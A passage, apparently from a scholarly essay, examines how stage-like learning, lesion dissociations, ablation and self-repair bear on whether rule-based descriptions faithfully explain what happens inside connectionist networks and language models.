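Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman answered part of the objection in 1991. They trained networks with a hidden layer on 500 invented verbs and kept the set of verbs the same throughout. Individual irregular verbs still went from right to wrong and back again, at different times. Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell report in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) that many irregular verbs oscillate like this in children too, instead of all declining together. Their own network, a more modern design, showed similar oscillations in verbs such as *cling*. Overregularisation therefore doesn't require a change in the training set, although these networks don't reproduce a long early period in which a child makes no such errors.

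Other researchers think networks still respond too much to frequency. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) points out that children overregularise however common the regular pattern is, and says networks have persistently failed to reproduce this over forty years. *Are we there yet?* (2019) is less critical. It says modern networks have overcome many of the old faults, but there is too little evidence to call them good models of how people inflect words.

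*How do we get there?* (2022) reports that when transformers learned the past tense, their performance on regular verbs depended heavily on how many different regular verbs the training data contained, but not on how often each one occurred. For irregular verbs, the reverse was true. These frequency effects would appear if the network learned a general step from variety and a list of exceptions from repetition. They would also appear if many different verbs strengthened shared connections while repetition strengthened the connections for one verb, as in the 1986 network, so they can't show on their own that there are two components.

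### The balance scale

Psychologists have studied rule-like stages most closely in a task that Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget introduced. A child sees a balance scale with weights on numbered pegs on each side, while a block holds the arms still. The child has to predict whether the scale will tip left, tip right or balance.

In 1976, Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules to predict which side of a balance scale will fall, usually moving from the simpler to the more complex. Children using Rule I compare only the number of weights. If there are three weights on peg 2 on the left and two on peg 4 on the right, they predict that the left side will fall. With Rule II, they also compare distance, but only when the numbers of weights are equal, so they correctly choose the right side when there are three weights on peg 1 on the left and three on peg 4 on the right. With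 Rule III, they always consider both, and guess when one side has more weights and the other has its weights further out. With Rule IV, they multiply weight by distance to get the torque on each side. In the first example the torques are 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8, so the right side falls.

The table shows what each rule predicts for five kinds of problem. The answers in the last column are always correct.

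| Left side | Right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 2 | left | left | left | left |
| 3 weights, peg 1 | 3 weights, peg 4 | balance | right | right | right |
| 5 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 3 | left | left | guess | left |
| 3 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 4 | left | left | guess | right |
| 4 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 4 | left | left | guess | balance |

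On problems like the one in the third row, children should do well at first, get worse when they reach Rule III, and then recover. A rule account thus predicts a U-shaped curve even though the problems stay the same.

Siegler gave each participant 24 problems and credited them with a rule if it matched at least 20 of their answers. About 93 per cent of his participants over the age of four met this standard for one of the rules. The standard measures fidelity and has the same weaknesses as fidelity measures elsewhere. For example, it can overlook that children are more likely to answer as a more advanced rule predicts when the two torques differ greatly. The size of the difference would not affect a child who always ignored distance or always used it in the same way.

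James McClelland built a network for this task in 1989. *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009) describes a version with 20 input units. Each side of the scale has one unit for each possible number of weights and one for each peg. Two hidden units receive only the numbers of weights, and two others receive only the distances. All four connect to two output units, one for each side of the scale. An output above two-thirds counts as a prediction that its side will fall, and if both outputs are between one-third and two-thirds, the prediction is that the scale will balance.

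The training set contained all 625 combinations of one to five weights on one of five pegs on each side. It also contained nine extra copies of every problem with equal distances, so the two distances were equal in 71 per cent of the 1,750 problems. McClelland had reasoned that children more often see cases in which only the weights differ. The network learned about weight first and distance later, and its answers during training mostly fitted Siegler's rules.

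As with the past tense, the designer's choices influenced the stages. Dawson and Zimmerman (2003), in *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model*, report that without the extra problems and the separate hidden units, McClelland's network learned too fast and often skipped the first two stages. But the mixture of problems stayed the same throughout training, so while it can explain why weight came first, the transitions must have come from the way the network learned.

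### Looking for a discontinuity

Researchers studying the balance scale task then disagreed about whether children really jump from one rule to the next. Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, treat development as progress through a series of increasingly complex rules. Others think children gradually become more sensitive to distance, and that the rules only roughly describe the result.

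Van der Maas and Molenaar proposed to settle such questions with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that jump when their causes change smoothly. In its best-known model, the cusp, two causes *x* and *y* determine a behaviour *z*, which settles at a solution of

*z*³ − *yz* − *x* = 0

If *y* is 0, then *z* is the cube root of *x* and changes without a jump. But if *y* is 3 and *x* slowly rises from −3, *z* rises slowly to −1 as *x* reaches 2, then jumps to 2. If *x* then falls, *z* declines slowly to 1 and drops to −2 only when *x* reaches −2, not when it passes back through 2. Values of *z* between −1 and 1 are unstable, so the system never settles there.

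Researchers use the term "catastrophe flags" for the signs of such a jump. One is bimodality, in which scores cluster around two values. Others are an inaccessible region between the clusters, a sudden jump from one to the other, and hysteresis, in which the jump back occurs at a different point from the jump forward. Zeeman's example of hysteresis is a frightened dog that needs a lot of provocation before it attacks, but then keeps attacking even after its anger has faded.

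The equation has no term for rules. Water undergoes the same general kind of discontinuity when it boils, without following a program. If children show the flags, that is evidence of a jump, but more evidence is needed to show that a new rule caused it.

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated McClelland's simulations. They tested the transition from Rule I to Rule II for bimodality, an inaccessible region and a sudden jump, and found no evidence of a stage transition. They concluded that such networks couldn't reproduce what similar analyses had found in children.

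Raijmakers and colleagues also ran a test that bears more directly on what is inside the network. In a discrimination-shift task, a learner sorts objects that vary in features such as colour and size. Suppose the objects are large black, small black, large white and small white, and the learner first learns to choose the black ones. The experimenter may then reverse the rule, so that white is correct, or switch it to size, so that large is correct. The reversal changes the right response to all four objects, while the switch changes it for only two. A learner that has linked each object to a response separately should find the switch easier. One that has an internal state for "go by colour" may find the reversal easier, because it only has to swap the responses attached to that state. The networks learned as if they had linked objects directly to responses, without an intermediate rule.

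A symbolic system can also fail the tests for discontinuity. In *Simulations of Stagewise Development with a Symbolic Architecture*, Gobet modelled the balance scale with a program that sorts problems through a growing tree of explicit tests, such as how many weights are on the left, and attaches responses to the branches. The program's answers matched one of Siegler's rules 78 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for a version of McClelland's network. Its scores during the transition showed neither clear bimodality nor an inaccessible region, and a statistical test found no sudden jump. Gobet called the results preliminary, and they come from only four runs, which he selected because they passed through the first three rules. They still illustrate how a symbolic system can acquire Siegler's rules gradually, because each rule emerged from several branches of the tree instead of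 being added all at once.

### Networks that grow, and networks that multiply

Thomas Shultz and his colleagues used cascade-correlation, a method that starts with a network that has no hidden units and adds one during training whenever the network's errors stop falling. In experiments that Dawson and Zimmerman describe, Shultz's group trained 16 such networks on a set of problems that grew by one in every round. Most passed through all four of Siegler's stages in order, and most of the others kept to the order but didn't reach the last stage. In a later version, all 625 problems were available from the beginning, and the researchers built the preference for weight into the network's starting state instead.

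These networks add hidden units during learning, but that alone doesn't meet the third test, because a new hidden unit isn't necessarily a component of a rule. To show that one unit produced the change from Rule II to Rule III, for instance, a researcher would have to remove it and find that the network went back to Rule II, with its answers otherwise unchanged.

*Re-thinking stages of cognitive development* (2007), by Philip Quinlan and colleagues, raises doubts about whether cascade-correlation networks even behave as the rules predict. Siegler's method can find only the rules that the researcher has thought of. Quinlan and colleagues instead used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts test-takers into a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. For example, a group that almost always says "balance" when only the distances differ looks like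 a group of Rule I users. They found that the networks' answers matched some of the rules that people use and others that nobody had seen in people, but showed no real mastery of torque.

Schapiro and McClelland distrust this method because it assumes there are separate groups to find. If children's sensitivity to distance varies smoothly, the analysis will still divide them into classes. The two also show that the results can change with the constraints the researcher chooses. These are reasons for caution about findings of discrete rules, but they don't account for the networks' difficulties with torque.

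Dawson and Zimmerman trained another network, with four hidden units, until it answered all 625 problems correctly, which took 4,120 rounds. Siegler's method would credit it with Rule IV. Dawson and Zimmerman then compared the total input to each hidden unit with two formulas. One takes the difference in torque between the two sides. The other adds the number of weights to their distance on each side and compares the sums. Ignoring sign, the correlations with torque were 0.92, 0.92, 0.87 and 0.92, and those with the additive formula were 0.97, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.97. They concluded that the hidden units approximate the additive rule, each responding to a different range of its results.

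The additive formula can't fully describe the network, because it gives wrong answers that the network doesn't give. For example, four weights on peg 4 and five weights on peg 3 both add up to 8, but their torques are 16 and 15. The correlations also fit a formula that adds logarithms. Since log(*w* × *d*) = log *w* + log *d*, a unit that adds logarithms can compare torques exactly without multiplying, and this network could learn to do so because it has separate connections for different numbers of weights and different pegs. Across the 625 problems, such a comparison has a correlation of 0.97 with the additive formula and 0.92 with the difference in torque, the same figures as for three of the four hidden units. Other formulas could produce similar correlations, so this doesn't prove that the network uses logarithms. But a hidden unit can correlate better with the additive formula than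 with the difference in torque and still provide the exact comparison of torques used in Rule IV.

### The signs of a jump without a new component

The best evidence for a jump in children came from a 2001 study by Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas, who tested 314 children aged 6 to 10. One part used nine problems with equal weights, in which the difference between the two distances rose from 1 to 5 and then fell back to 1. A child who relied on Rule I would say "balance" every time, but a child about to move beyond that rule might start answering correctly once the difference was large enough to notice.

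The important answers are the ones the child gives as the difference falls again. If the correct answers stop at the same difference where they started, the child may just notice large differences and miss small ones. If they stop at a smaller difference, the pattern is hysteresis, and if they continue to the end, it counts as a sudden jump. Jansen and van der Maas found both patterns, along with bimodal scores and a partly inaccessible region. They also looked for a fifth flag, divergence, but didn't find it.

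Schapiro and McClelland gave almost the same test to McClelland's network at 56 points during training, in ten separate runs. Its scores were bimodal, but it showed no hysteresis and no sudden jumps. They then made two changes. They added a little random noise, and they let the network's attention shift during the test. The activation of a hidden unit became

*a* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*g* × net))

where net is its total input and *g*, called the gain, determines how strongly the unit responds. The units for weight had one gain and those for distance another. After each answer, the program adjusted both gains to make that answer more definite. Outputs of 0.83 and 0.21, for instance, count as "left falls", so the gains moved in the direction that would bring the outputs closer to 1 and 0. A network that had just used distance therefore tended to rely on it more in the next problem.

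The table gives the share of test sessions with each pattern.

| Correct answers stop | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a smaller difference (hysteresis) | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Never (sudden jump) | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| At the same difference | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

The extended network had the same units throughout, and its connections and gains changed gradually, so Rule II was not a separate component that appeared at the transition. Even hysteresis, which some researchers had treated as sufficient evidence for a discontinuous transition, therefore doesn't show that a new component was added.

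Bimodal scores are even weaker evidence. If a network does not use distance in 20 of its 56 test sessions, uses it reliably in 30 and falls somewhere in between in six, its scores will form two clusters even if every step between them was small.

The extended network doesn't match the children perfectly. In another part of the study, the children took the same short test before and after the main series, with a score of 1 corresponding to Rule I and 4 to Rule II. Of the 54 children who started at 1 and improved, 20 went straight to 4. The network did so in only 7 of the 65 sessions in which it started at 1 and improved. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may use explicit rules. They also added the shifting attention because the original network had failed, so the good fit isn't a successful prediction. Still, a single system that produces the flags without a new rule is enough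 to show that the flags don't require one.

### A slow change behind a sudden one

Researchers can study learning more closely in a network than in a child, because they can save copies of the network during training and examine each one. Nanda and colleagues did this with a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. It had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), but it took thousands more before it quickly learned to add pairs it had not been trained on. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". The network's outputs alone suggest that it discovered how to add late in training.

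Nanda and colleagues used two progress measures, both based on the five frequencies the finished network relies on, to find out when the adding mechanism had formed. To compute the restricted loss, they kept only those frequencies in the network's scores and measured how well it did. This loss falls as the mechanism becomes able to do the task alone. To compute the excluded loss, they removed only those frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs. Memorised answers should mostly stay correct, because memorisation isn't confined to a few frequencies. The excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to depend on the adding mechanism, even for pairs it has already memorised.

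Between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary loss on new pairs stayed high, but the excluded loss was rising and the restricted loss had begun to fall. The mechanism was growing while memorised answers still interfered with it. The network then lost most of what it had memorised, and its loss on new pairs dropped steeply. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours a single mechanism for all pairs over a separate answer for each.

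This is much better evidence than a learning curve that a component is forming, because the measures identify what is growing and track its causal contribution to the answers by removing it or isolating it. The same data show why the timing of a behavioural change can mislead, since the sudden improvement marks the removal of the old method more than the arrival of the new one.

But the measures can't establish which rule-based description is correct, since a network developing the Pizza algorithm could produce the same rise and fall as one developing the Clock algorithm. Nanda and colleagues also had to analyse the finished network before they knew which frequencies to track.

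### How language models acquire grammar

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach in language models to the grammatical rule that a verb agrees with its subject, as in "the key to the cabinet is" and "the keys to the cabinet are". To follow this rule, a model has to register whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the verb's position, and choose the matching form.

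The study used saved copies of Pythia-1B and of ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M that had started from different random weights. A pair of sentences counted as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both. At steps 256 and 512 of training, the models always preferred the singular, so each got fewer than 2 per cent of the pairs right. Median accuracy in the ten smaller models was 96.9 per cent by step 2,000 of 143,000, and 91.7 per cent at the end of training. Behaviour alone would suggest that the models acquired the rule in the first 2 per cent of training and then kept it.

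Inside the models, the change continued. Yao and colleagues used two measures of how much a set of neurons (hidden units) contributes to agreement. Let G be the model's average preference for the verb that suits the original sentence, measured as the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. Then

necessity = (G − G with the neurons fixed at their averages) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after the swap) / (G − G for the other sentence)

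The swap is an interchange intervention between the two sentences of a pair. If G is 3 for "the key", −3 for "the keys", and 0 after the swap, sufficiency is 3/6, or 50 per cent.

They then estimated the smallest set of top-ranked neurons at the subject's position that scored at least 50 per cent on both measures. The sets tended to shrink early in training, though not steadily. In Pythia-1B, the set had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Of the 21 neurons, 18 were still in the set at the end of training, but the attention heads involved changed. Two heads controlled agreement early in training, and a different head did so later. In the finished model, 18 neurons and one head carried most of the signal, and this circuit also worked for other kinds of sentence.

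The description "register the subject's number, carry it to the verb, choose the form" could be faithful both early and late in training, even though different components would carry out the second step. Earlier work that Yao and colleagues cite found that, in several tasks, the algorithm stayed stable while the components changed. Researchers therefore have to establish which components match which steps for a particular copy of a network. The components may keep changing even after the network reaches high accuracy.

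The order in which networks acquire different rules also depends heavily on their training. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, studied small transformers that learned artificial languages. A grammar for such a language often contains smaller grammars, as the grammar of an English sentence contains one for noun phrases. If a sentence uses part *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the network handles each part the same way wherever it occurs, the network's total error is

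D = *p*₁D₁ + *p*₂D₂ + … + *pₖ*Dₖ

where Dᵢ measures how far its predictions for part *i* are from the correct probabilities. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, progress on any of three parts lowers the total straight away, so training has no need to finish one before starting the next. Schulz and colleagues found that their transformers did learn the parts in parallel, whereas children master simple structures first.

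They contrast this with an earlier study in which transformers learned a grammar in separate stages. Those transformers had to predict only the last symbol of each string, and their grammars had no recursion (rules that can apply to their own results). So the task and the grammar can affect whether stages appear, even when the architecture is the same.

Schulz and colleagues also trained some networks on one part of a grammar before training them on the whole. This improved final performance only in networks that were very small relative to the grammar, but it consistently made the networks' internal states reflect the grammar's parts more clearly. The order of training can therefore make one network's internal states match the rule-based description better than another's, even when the two perform about equally well.

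Two studies add to the doubts about inferring rules from the order in which a network learns. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports that transformers learn the most general patterns of an artificial language first, apply them too widely, and add narrower restrictions later. That resembles overregularisation, but it could reflect either a rule gaining exceptions or statistics becoming more precise. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) compares models trained on different kinds of text. Knowledge of verb meanings was furthest ahead of knowledge of grammar in models trained on speech to children, and the gap was much smaller in models trained on written text. Part of the order therefore comes from the data, which is a milder form of the problem that Pinker and Prince found in the past-tense network.

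### Connecting a stage to a component

The findings that best separate a faithful rule account from a heuristic one link a change in behaviour to a component that researchers can identify and manipulate. For the two-step past-tense program, a researcher could save copies of a network throughout training and change the result of the lookup to "not found" in each copy. If the program is a faithful description, then from some point in training this intervention will turn *go* into *goed*, *sing* into *singed* and *hit* into *hitted*, and new verbs will start to take *-ed* at about the same time. If the intervention began to work at different times for different verbs, spread over thousands of training rounds, the account of one shared step would be wrong for that period, even if the network's outputs already fitted it.

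Further training can also serve as a test, as in the discrimination-shift experiments. A researcher could retrain a trained network on ten regular verbs with a new ending, so that *walk* becomes *walko*. If one component attaches the ending to all regular verbs, the others should change too, including those that sound nothing like the ten, while *went* and *sang* should stay the same. If the change spread only to verbs that sound like *walk*, that would count against a single *-ed* step. A change that spread widely would be weaker evidence for such a step, since retraining, like editing, can create a common cause. The researcher would still have to check that the changed connections belong to the part that originally attached *-ed*.

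## Patterns of failure: damage and errors

Removing a component tests a rule account more directly than retraining the component does, because the step attributed to it should fail while the others still work. Psychologists applied the same reasoning to brain injuries long before researchers deliberately damaged networks. A rule account also predicts which inputs will be harder for an undamaged network and what form its errors will take. An account can pass one of these tests and fail the other, because damage shows which parts an ability depends on, while ordinary errors show where the procedure breaks down.

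### Double dissociations

Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) gives two patients with reading problems as a well-known example of a double dissociation, in which one patient does much better on the first of two tasks and another does much better on the second. KT could read every regular word and every invented word but only 47 per cent of irregular words. WB could read 90 per cent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists concluded from this pattern that people have one component with rules for turning letters into sounds and another that stores whole words.

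One patient wouldn't be enough for this conclusion. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares a single dissociation to a damaged knee that allows someone to walk but not run. Both activities use the same knee, but running demands more of it.

Even two patients with opposite patterns may have damage to the same component. Suppose two tasks draw on one resource. A patient with mild damage scores 60 per cent on the first task and 90 on the second, and a patient with severe damage scores 40 and 10. Each patient does better on a different task, but the mildly damaged patient beats the other on both. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact. Ruling it out requires each patient to beat the other on one of the tasks, as KT and WB presumably did.

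### Networks that dissociate without separate rules

We cannot infer separate components from a double dissociation if a network without such components can produce one. David Plaut reported an example in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), using a network that he and Tim Shallice had built to pronounce written words by way of their meanings.

In *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1991) trained a network on 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as *tart* and *tact*. They represented meanings with 98 features. Concrete words had 18.2 of these on average, and abstract words had 4.7. Activity passes from letters to meanings through ten intermediate units. Ten "clean-up" units then exchange signals with the meaning units and pull an inexact meaning towards the nearest learned one. A similar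 arrangement turns meanings into sounds.

The simulations were meant to explain the reading impairments of two patients. PW read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones, while CAV read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. Each patient read one kind of word better than the other patient did, so the difference is not simply due to one kind of word demanding more processing resources. In the network, cutting connections between the letters and the intermediate units mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while severe damage to the connections leading to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete words.

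The network processes both kinds of word through the same direct route and clean-up units. The features of a concrete word support each other through the clean-up units, so concrete words depend more on those units. Abstract words have few features and depend more on the direct route. Suppose a word needs a total input of 1. An abstract word gets 1.5 from the direct route and 0.3 from clean-up, and a concrete word gets 0.9 from each. If damage removes two-thirds of the direct input, the abstract word is left with 0.8 and fails, but the concrete word still has 1.2. If damage instead removes all the clean-up input, the concrete word fails with 0.9, but the abstract word still has 1.5. A researcher who saw only these results might propose the rule "if the word is concrete, use one route; otherwise, use the other", although every word uses both.

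Bullinaria thinks the dispute is mostly about the word "module", since Plaut damaged two parts of the network that have different functions. This is a fair point, and it limits what Plaut's result shows. The double dissociation did reveal a real difference between the two parts. It would have misled only someone who assumed that the parts differed in the same way as the tasks.

Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment using a simpler network with only letter units, meaning units, and connections among the meaning units. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of one set of connections at random. Cutting connections from letters to meanings usually harmed abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 copies were worse on concrete words. Cutting connections among the meaning units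 produced only the concrete deficit.

They count the first result as a double dissociation from a single location, since psychologists have traditionally needed only one patient of each kind. But some patients of each kind are bound to appear if random damage varies enough. If the gap between the two scores favours concrete words by one standard deviation on average, and the gaps follow a bell curve, about 16 patients in 100 will show the opposite gap. An average over 20 abstract words also fluctuates more than one over 60 concrete words. Juola and Plunkett argue more generally in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000) that the apparent dissociations in a network with a single mechanism are the tails of a bell curve. Plaut gave a similar warning after lesions of the same size and kind had widely differing effects in his own network. A researcher who can damage a network hundreds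 of times should report the whole distribution, not the two most striking cases.

### Regular and irregular verbs

Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg applied the same reasoning to the past tense in *Impairments in verb morphology after brain injury* (1999). Some patients have more trouble with irregular verbs such as *take*, and others with invented ones such as *wug*. This had seemed to show that the brain uses a rule for invented verbs and memory for irregular ones. Joanisse and Seidenberg trained a network that linked the sounds of verbs to their meanings and contained neither a rule nor a separate store of exceptions. Damage to the part for meanings mostly affected irregular verbs, because a verb's meaning helps the network get from *take* to *took*. Damage to the part for sounds mostly affected invented verbs, which have no meaning to help the network.

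Their network has two parts, and it shows that such parts may differ in the information they carry rather than in whether they apply rules. Because the network is divided, it doesn't show that a uniform network can produce a double dissociation. A selective deficit can also begin outside the mechanism that inflects verbs. The sound of *-ed* is faint, and a network that receives a degraded version of it during training has more trouble with regular verbs than with exceptions.

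In *Constructivist Neural Network Models of Cognitive Development* (2000), Westermann trained a network on German participles. Regular ones end in *-t*, as in *gemacht* ("made"), and most irregular ones end in *-n*, as in *gegangen* ("gone"). The network adds hidden units as it learns, which gives it a second route from input to output alongside its direct connections. When he removed connections, the network lost mainly the irregular participles and often gave them the regular ending, as German patients with a certain kind of aphasia do. Damaging one route or the other could produce a double dissociation. Westermann describes the network as a single mechanism that develops two kinds of representation. He accepts that a patient who had lost only regular participles would be evidence that the brain handles regular and irregular participles in different places.

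If a damaged network produces *goed*, the error fits both the two-step past-tense program and a network in which regular and irregular verbs share all their connections. Destroying the program's list of exceptions should produce *goed*, not silence or a random string. But Westermann's network also makes errors of this kind without having a list, and Bullinaria explains why such errors are common. In a network that reads aloud, the regular pronunciation of a letter is usually the closest alternative to an irregular one, so when damage weakens the response to *pint*, the network is most likely to rhyme it with *tint*.

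### Small networks and frequent words

Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued in 1995 that a large network without separate components can produce only single dissociations when damaged, with regular items surviving better than irregular ones. Bullinaria illustrates the reason with a network of 10 input, 100 hidden and 10 output units. He trained it on 200 regular pairs, which follow a simple pattern, and 20 random, irregular ones. Changes to the weights for one regular pair help the others, so the network learns these pairs sooner, and their outputs end up further above the threshold for a correct answer. Damage moves all the outputs back towards the threshold, so the irregular pairs, which the network learned last, are lost first.

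Small networks can break this pattern by accident. Suppose an output unit needs a positive total and has a total of 3. Losing one contribution hardly matters if the total is the sum of 100 contributions of 0.03, but if it is the sum of 8 and −5, losing the 8 leaves −5 and changes the answer. A single connection can then behave like a separate component. In Bullinaria's network, such large contributions were rare with 100 hidden units but common with 30. He estimates that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before its dissociations are reliable.

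A difference in frequency can also look like evidence of a rule. Virginia Marchman reported in 1993 that damage to her past-tense network harmed regular verbs more than irregular ones, but she had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones. When Bullinaria made half of his pairs 20 times more frequent than the rest, the frequent irregular pairs survived damage better than the rare regular ones. He also found that uniform damage to a network without modules can produce a strong double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones, because the advantages of frequency and regularity fade at different rates under different kinds of damage. To support a claim about an *-ed* component, a test would need to use regular and irregular verbs that are equally common.

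### The choice of damage

*On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) lists five ways researchers have damaged networks: cutting connections, adding noise to the weights, removing units, adding noise to activations, and shrinking all the weights by the same factor. Most studies use one and assume that the others would give the same result.

Guest and colleagues tested this assumption on a model of how people store knowledge about objects. An earlier group had used the model to explain why patients with semantic dementia lose knowledge of all kinds of things, whereas those with a form of encephalitis often have particular trouble with living things. The group reproduced the first pattern by cutting connections and the second by adding noise to the weights, and proposed that the two diseases damage the same system in different ways.

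The model links names, descriptions and visual features through a central set of units. Guest and colleagues trained 20 copies on each of two sets of 48 objects. One set came with a published version of the model, and they generated the other from a template in the original paper. They damaged every copy ten times at each level of severity and measured how well it could still name animals and artefacts (man-made objects). The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the area between the accuracy curves for the two categories. Positive numbers mean accuracy stayed higher for artefacts.

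| Damage | First training set | Second training set |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | −0.001 to 0.007 | −0.022 to −0.016 |
| Noise in weights | 0.068 to 0.079 | 0.014 to 0.026 |
| Removing central units | 0.001 to 0.014 | −0.019 to −0.006 |
| Shrinking weights | 0.007 to 0.014 | −0.017 to −0.011 |

The first training set reproduced the earlier result. With the second, three of the four kinds of damage harmed artefacts more than animals. When Guest and colleagues generated 19 more sets from the same template, cutting connections and adding noise had consistent effects, but removing units and shrinking weights did not. The same architecture can therefore seem to have a fragile component for animals, a fragile component for artefacts, or neither, depending on the training examples and the kind of damage.

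In both training sets, animals resembled each other and had more features than artefacts did, but the difference in the number of features was larger in the first set, where birds had about 42 and tools about 25. In supplementary simulations, Guest and colleagues scrambled the features so that animals no longer resembled each other but still had more features than artefacts. Cutting connections still harmed artefacts more, while noise now affected both about equally, so the difference in the number of features alone was enough for the two kinds of damage to have different effects.

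They also rebuilt a second model of object knowledge, whose original description didn't give the range of the initial random weights. When these weights were between −0.01 and 0.01, mild damage harmed one kind of knowledge more and severe damage harmed the other more, which is a resource artefact. When they were between −0.1 and 0.1, the reversal disappeared. In a third model, which learned the action sequences for making tea and coffee, every kind of damage except shrinking the weights had much the same effect. So the choice of damage type doesn't always matter, but a researcher has to try several to find out.

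These results show that we cannot generally infer two rule components from a double dissociation. Chater reaches the same conclusion but adds that some deficits still count as evidence, because even a single dissociation can be a problem for a particular kind of model. For example, WB's difficulty with invented words is hard to reproduce in a network that reads all words by one route, since such networks lose irregular words first. A rule account of a network can be tested in the same way, by asking whether a specific rival without the proposed components would show the same losses. If the researcher has predicted which part to remove, and several kinds of damage to that part disrupt only one step, few rivals will be able to explain the results.

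### Compensation in language models

Researchers who study language models call this kind of damage ablation. They usually remove an attention head or a few neurons by setting their activity to zero or replacing it with an average, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse circuits. In language models, later layers can react to the damage and partly compensate for it, a difficulty that mostly didn't arise in the older networks.

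Kevin Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Ann and Ben. They found a few attention heads that copy the right name to the output. Removing these heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole attention layers. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and might have made a model less sensitive to missing parts.

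Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 3, and one head contributes 2 of that. When a researcher removes the head, a later head raises its own contribution from 0.5 to 2, so the lead falls only to 2.5. Judging from the outputs alone, the first head seems to matter very little, though it normally supplies two-thirds of the lead. So when an ability survives ablation, the network may not use the removed component, or it may have a substitute.

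A lost ability is also ambiguous, because the size of the loss includes the reaction of the later layers, which may make things worse. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that compensation was incomplete, varied greatly from one text to another, and sometimes overshot the original effect. An overshoot in the wrong place could ruin an answer to which the missing head contributed little. Setting a head's activity to zero can also give later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so they may fail because the input is strange rather than because they lack the head's information.

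Researchers can separate a component's own contribution from these reactions by holding the later parts at the activity they had before the ablation. In the example, the lead would then fall from 3 to 1, so the head's direct effect is 2. The overall fall was only 0.5, so later parts compensated for the other 1.5. Researchers can also remove a suspected substitute along with the original component. If the ability disappears only when both are gone, either one can carry out the step.

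The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the removed activity. Swapping in activity from a similar sentence, as in an interchange intervention, keeps the inputs to later layers closer to those seen in training than setting the activity to zero does. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson, 2024) instead searches for the constant value that harms performance least, so that the remaining loss is more likely to reflect missing information. Yao and colleagues' 2026 study of grammatical agreement required its neurons to be sufficient as well as necessary. This helps because a component whose removal merely disrupts later layers would not carry the signal by itself.

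The direct effect shows whether a component carries out a step when the network is intact, and the overall effect shows whether the network can work without it. A rule account that describes what normally happens, rather than what the network needs, can be faithful to the intact network even if ablation hardly changes the outputs. But it should then be possible to find what substitutes for the ablated component, because an account that explains every ablation without an effect by an unidentified substitute could never be shown to be wrong.

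### Errors in arithmetic

Arithmetic suits the test of ordinary errors because mistakes in the schoolbook method follow predictable patterns. Someone who forgets the carry when adding 36 and 59 gets 85 instead of 95. If a language model used this method imperfectly, its errors should be concentrated in sums with carries, and many of its wrong answers should be too low by exactly 10 or 100.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, examines how language models do arithmetic. The researchers tested four models released between 2021 and 2024 (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models) on short problems that the models had to answer without writing out any steps. They identified the parts of the models that affect the answers, then examined individual neurons. Many important neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and raised the scores of the answers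 associated with it. One neuron might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, another when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number, and another when the two numbers in the problem are the same.

No such neuron can do the calculation alone, but together they can pick out the answer. For example, 226 − 68 is 158. A neuron that promotes answers between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. One that promotes answers ending in 8 reduces these to 158, 168 and 178. One for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 rules out 168, and one for answers between 140 and 160 rules out 178. The order doesn't matter, because each neuron only adds to the answers' scores, without borrowing or carrying digits. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

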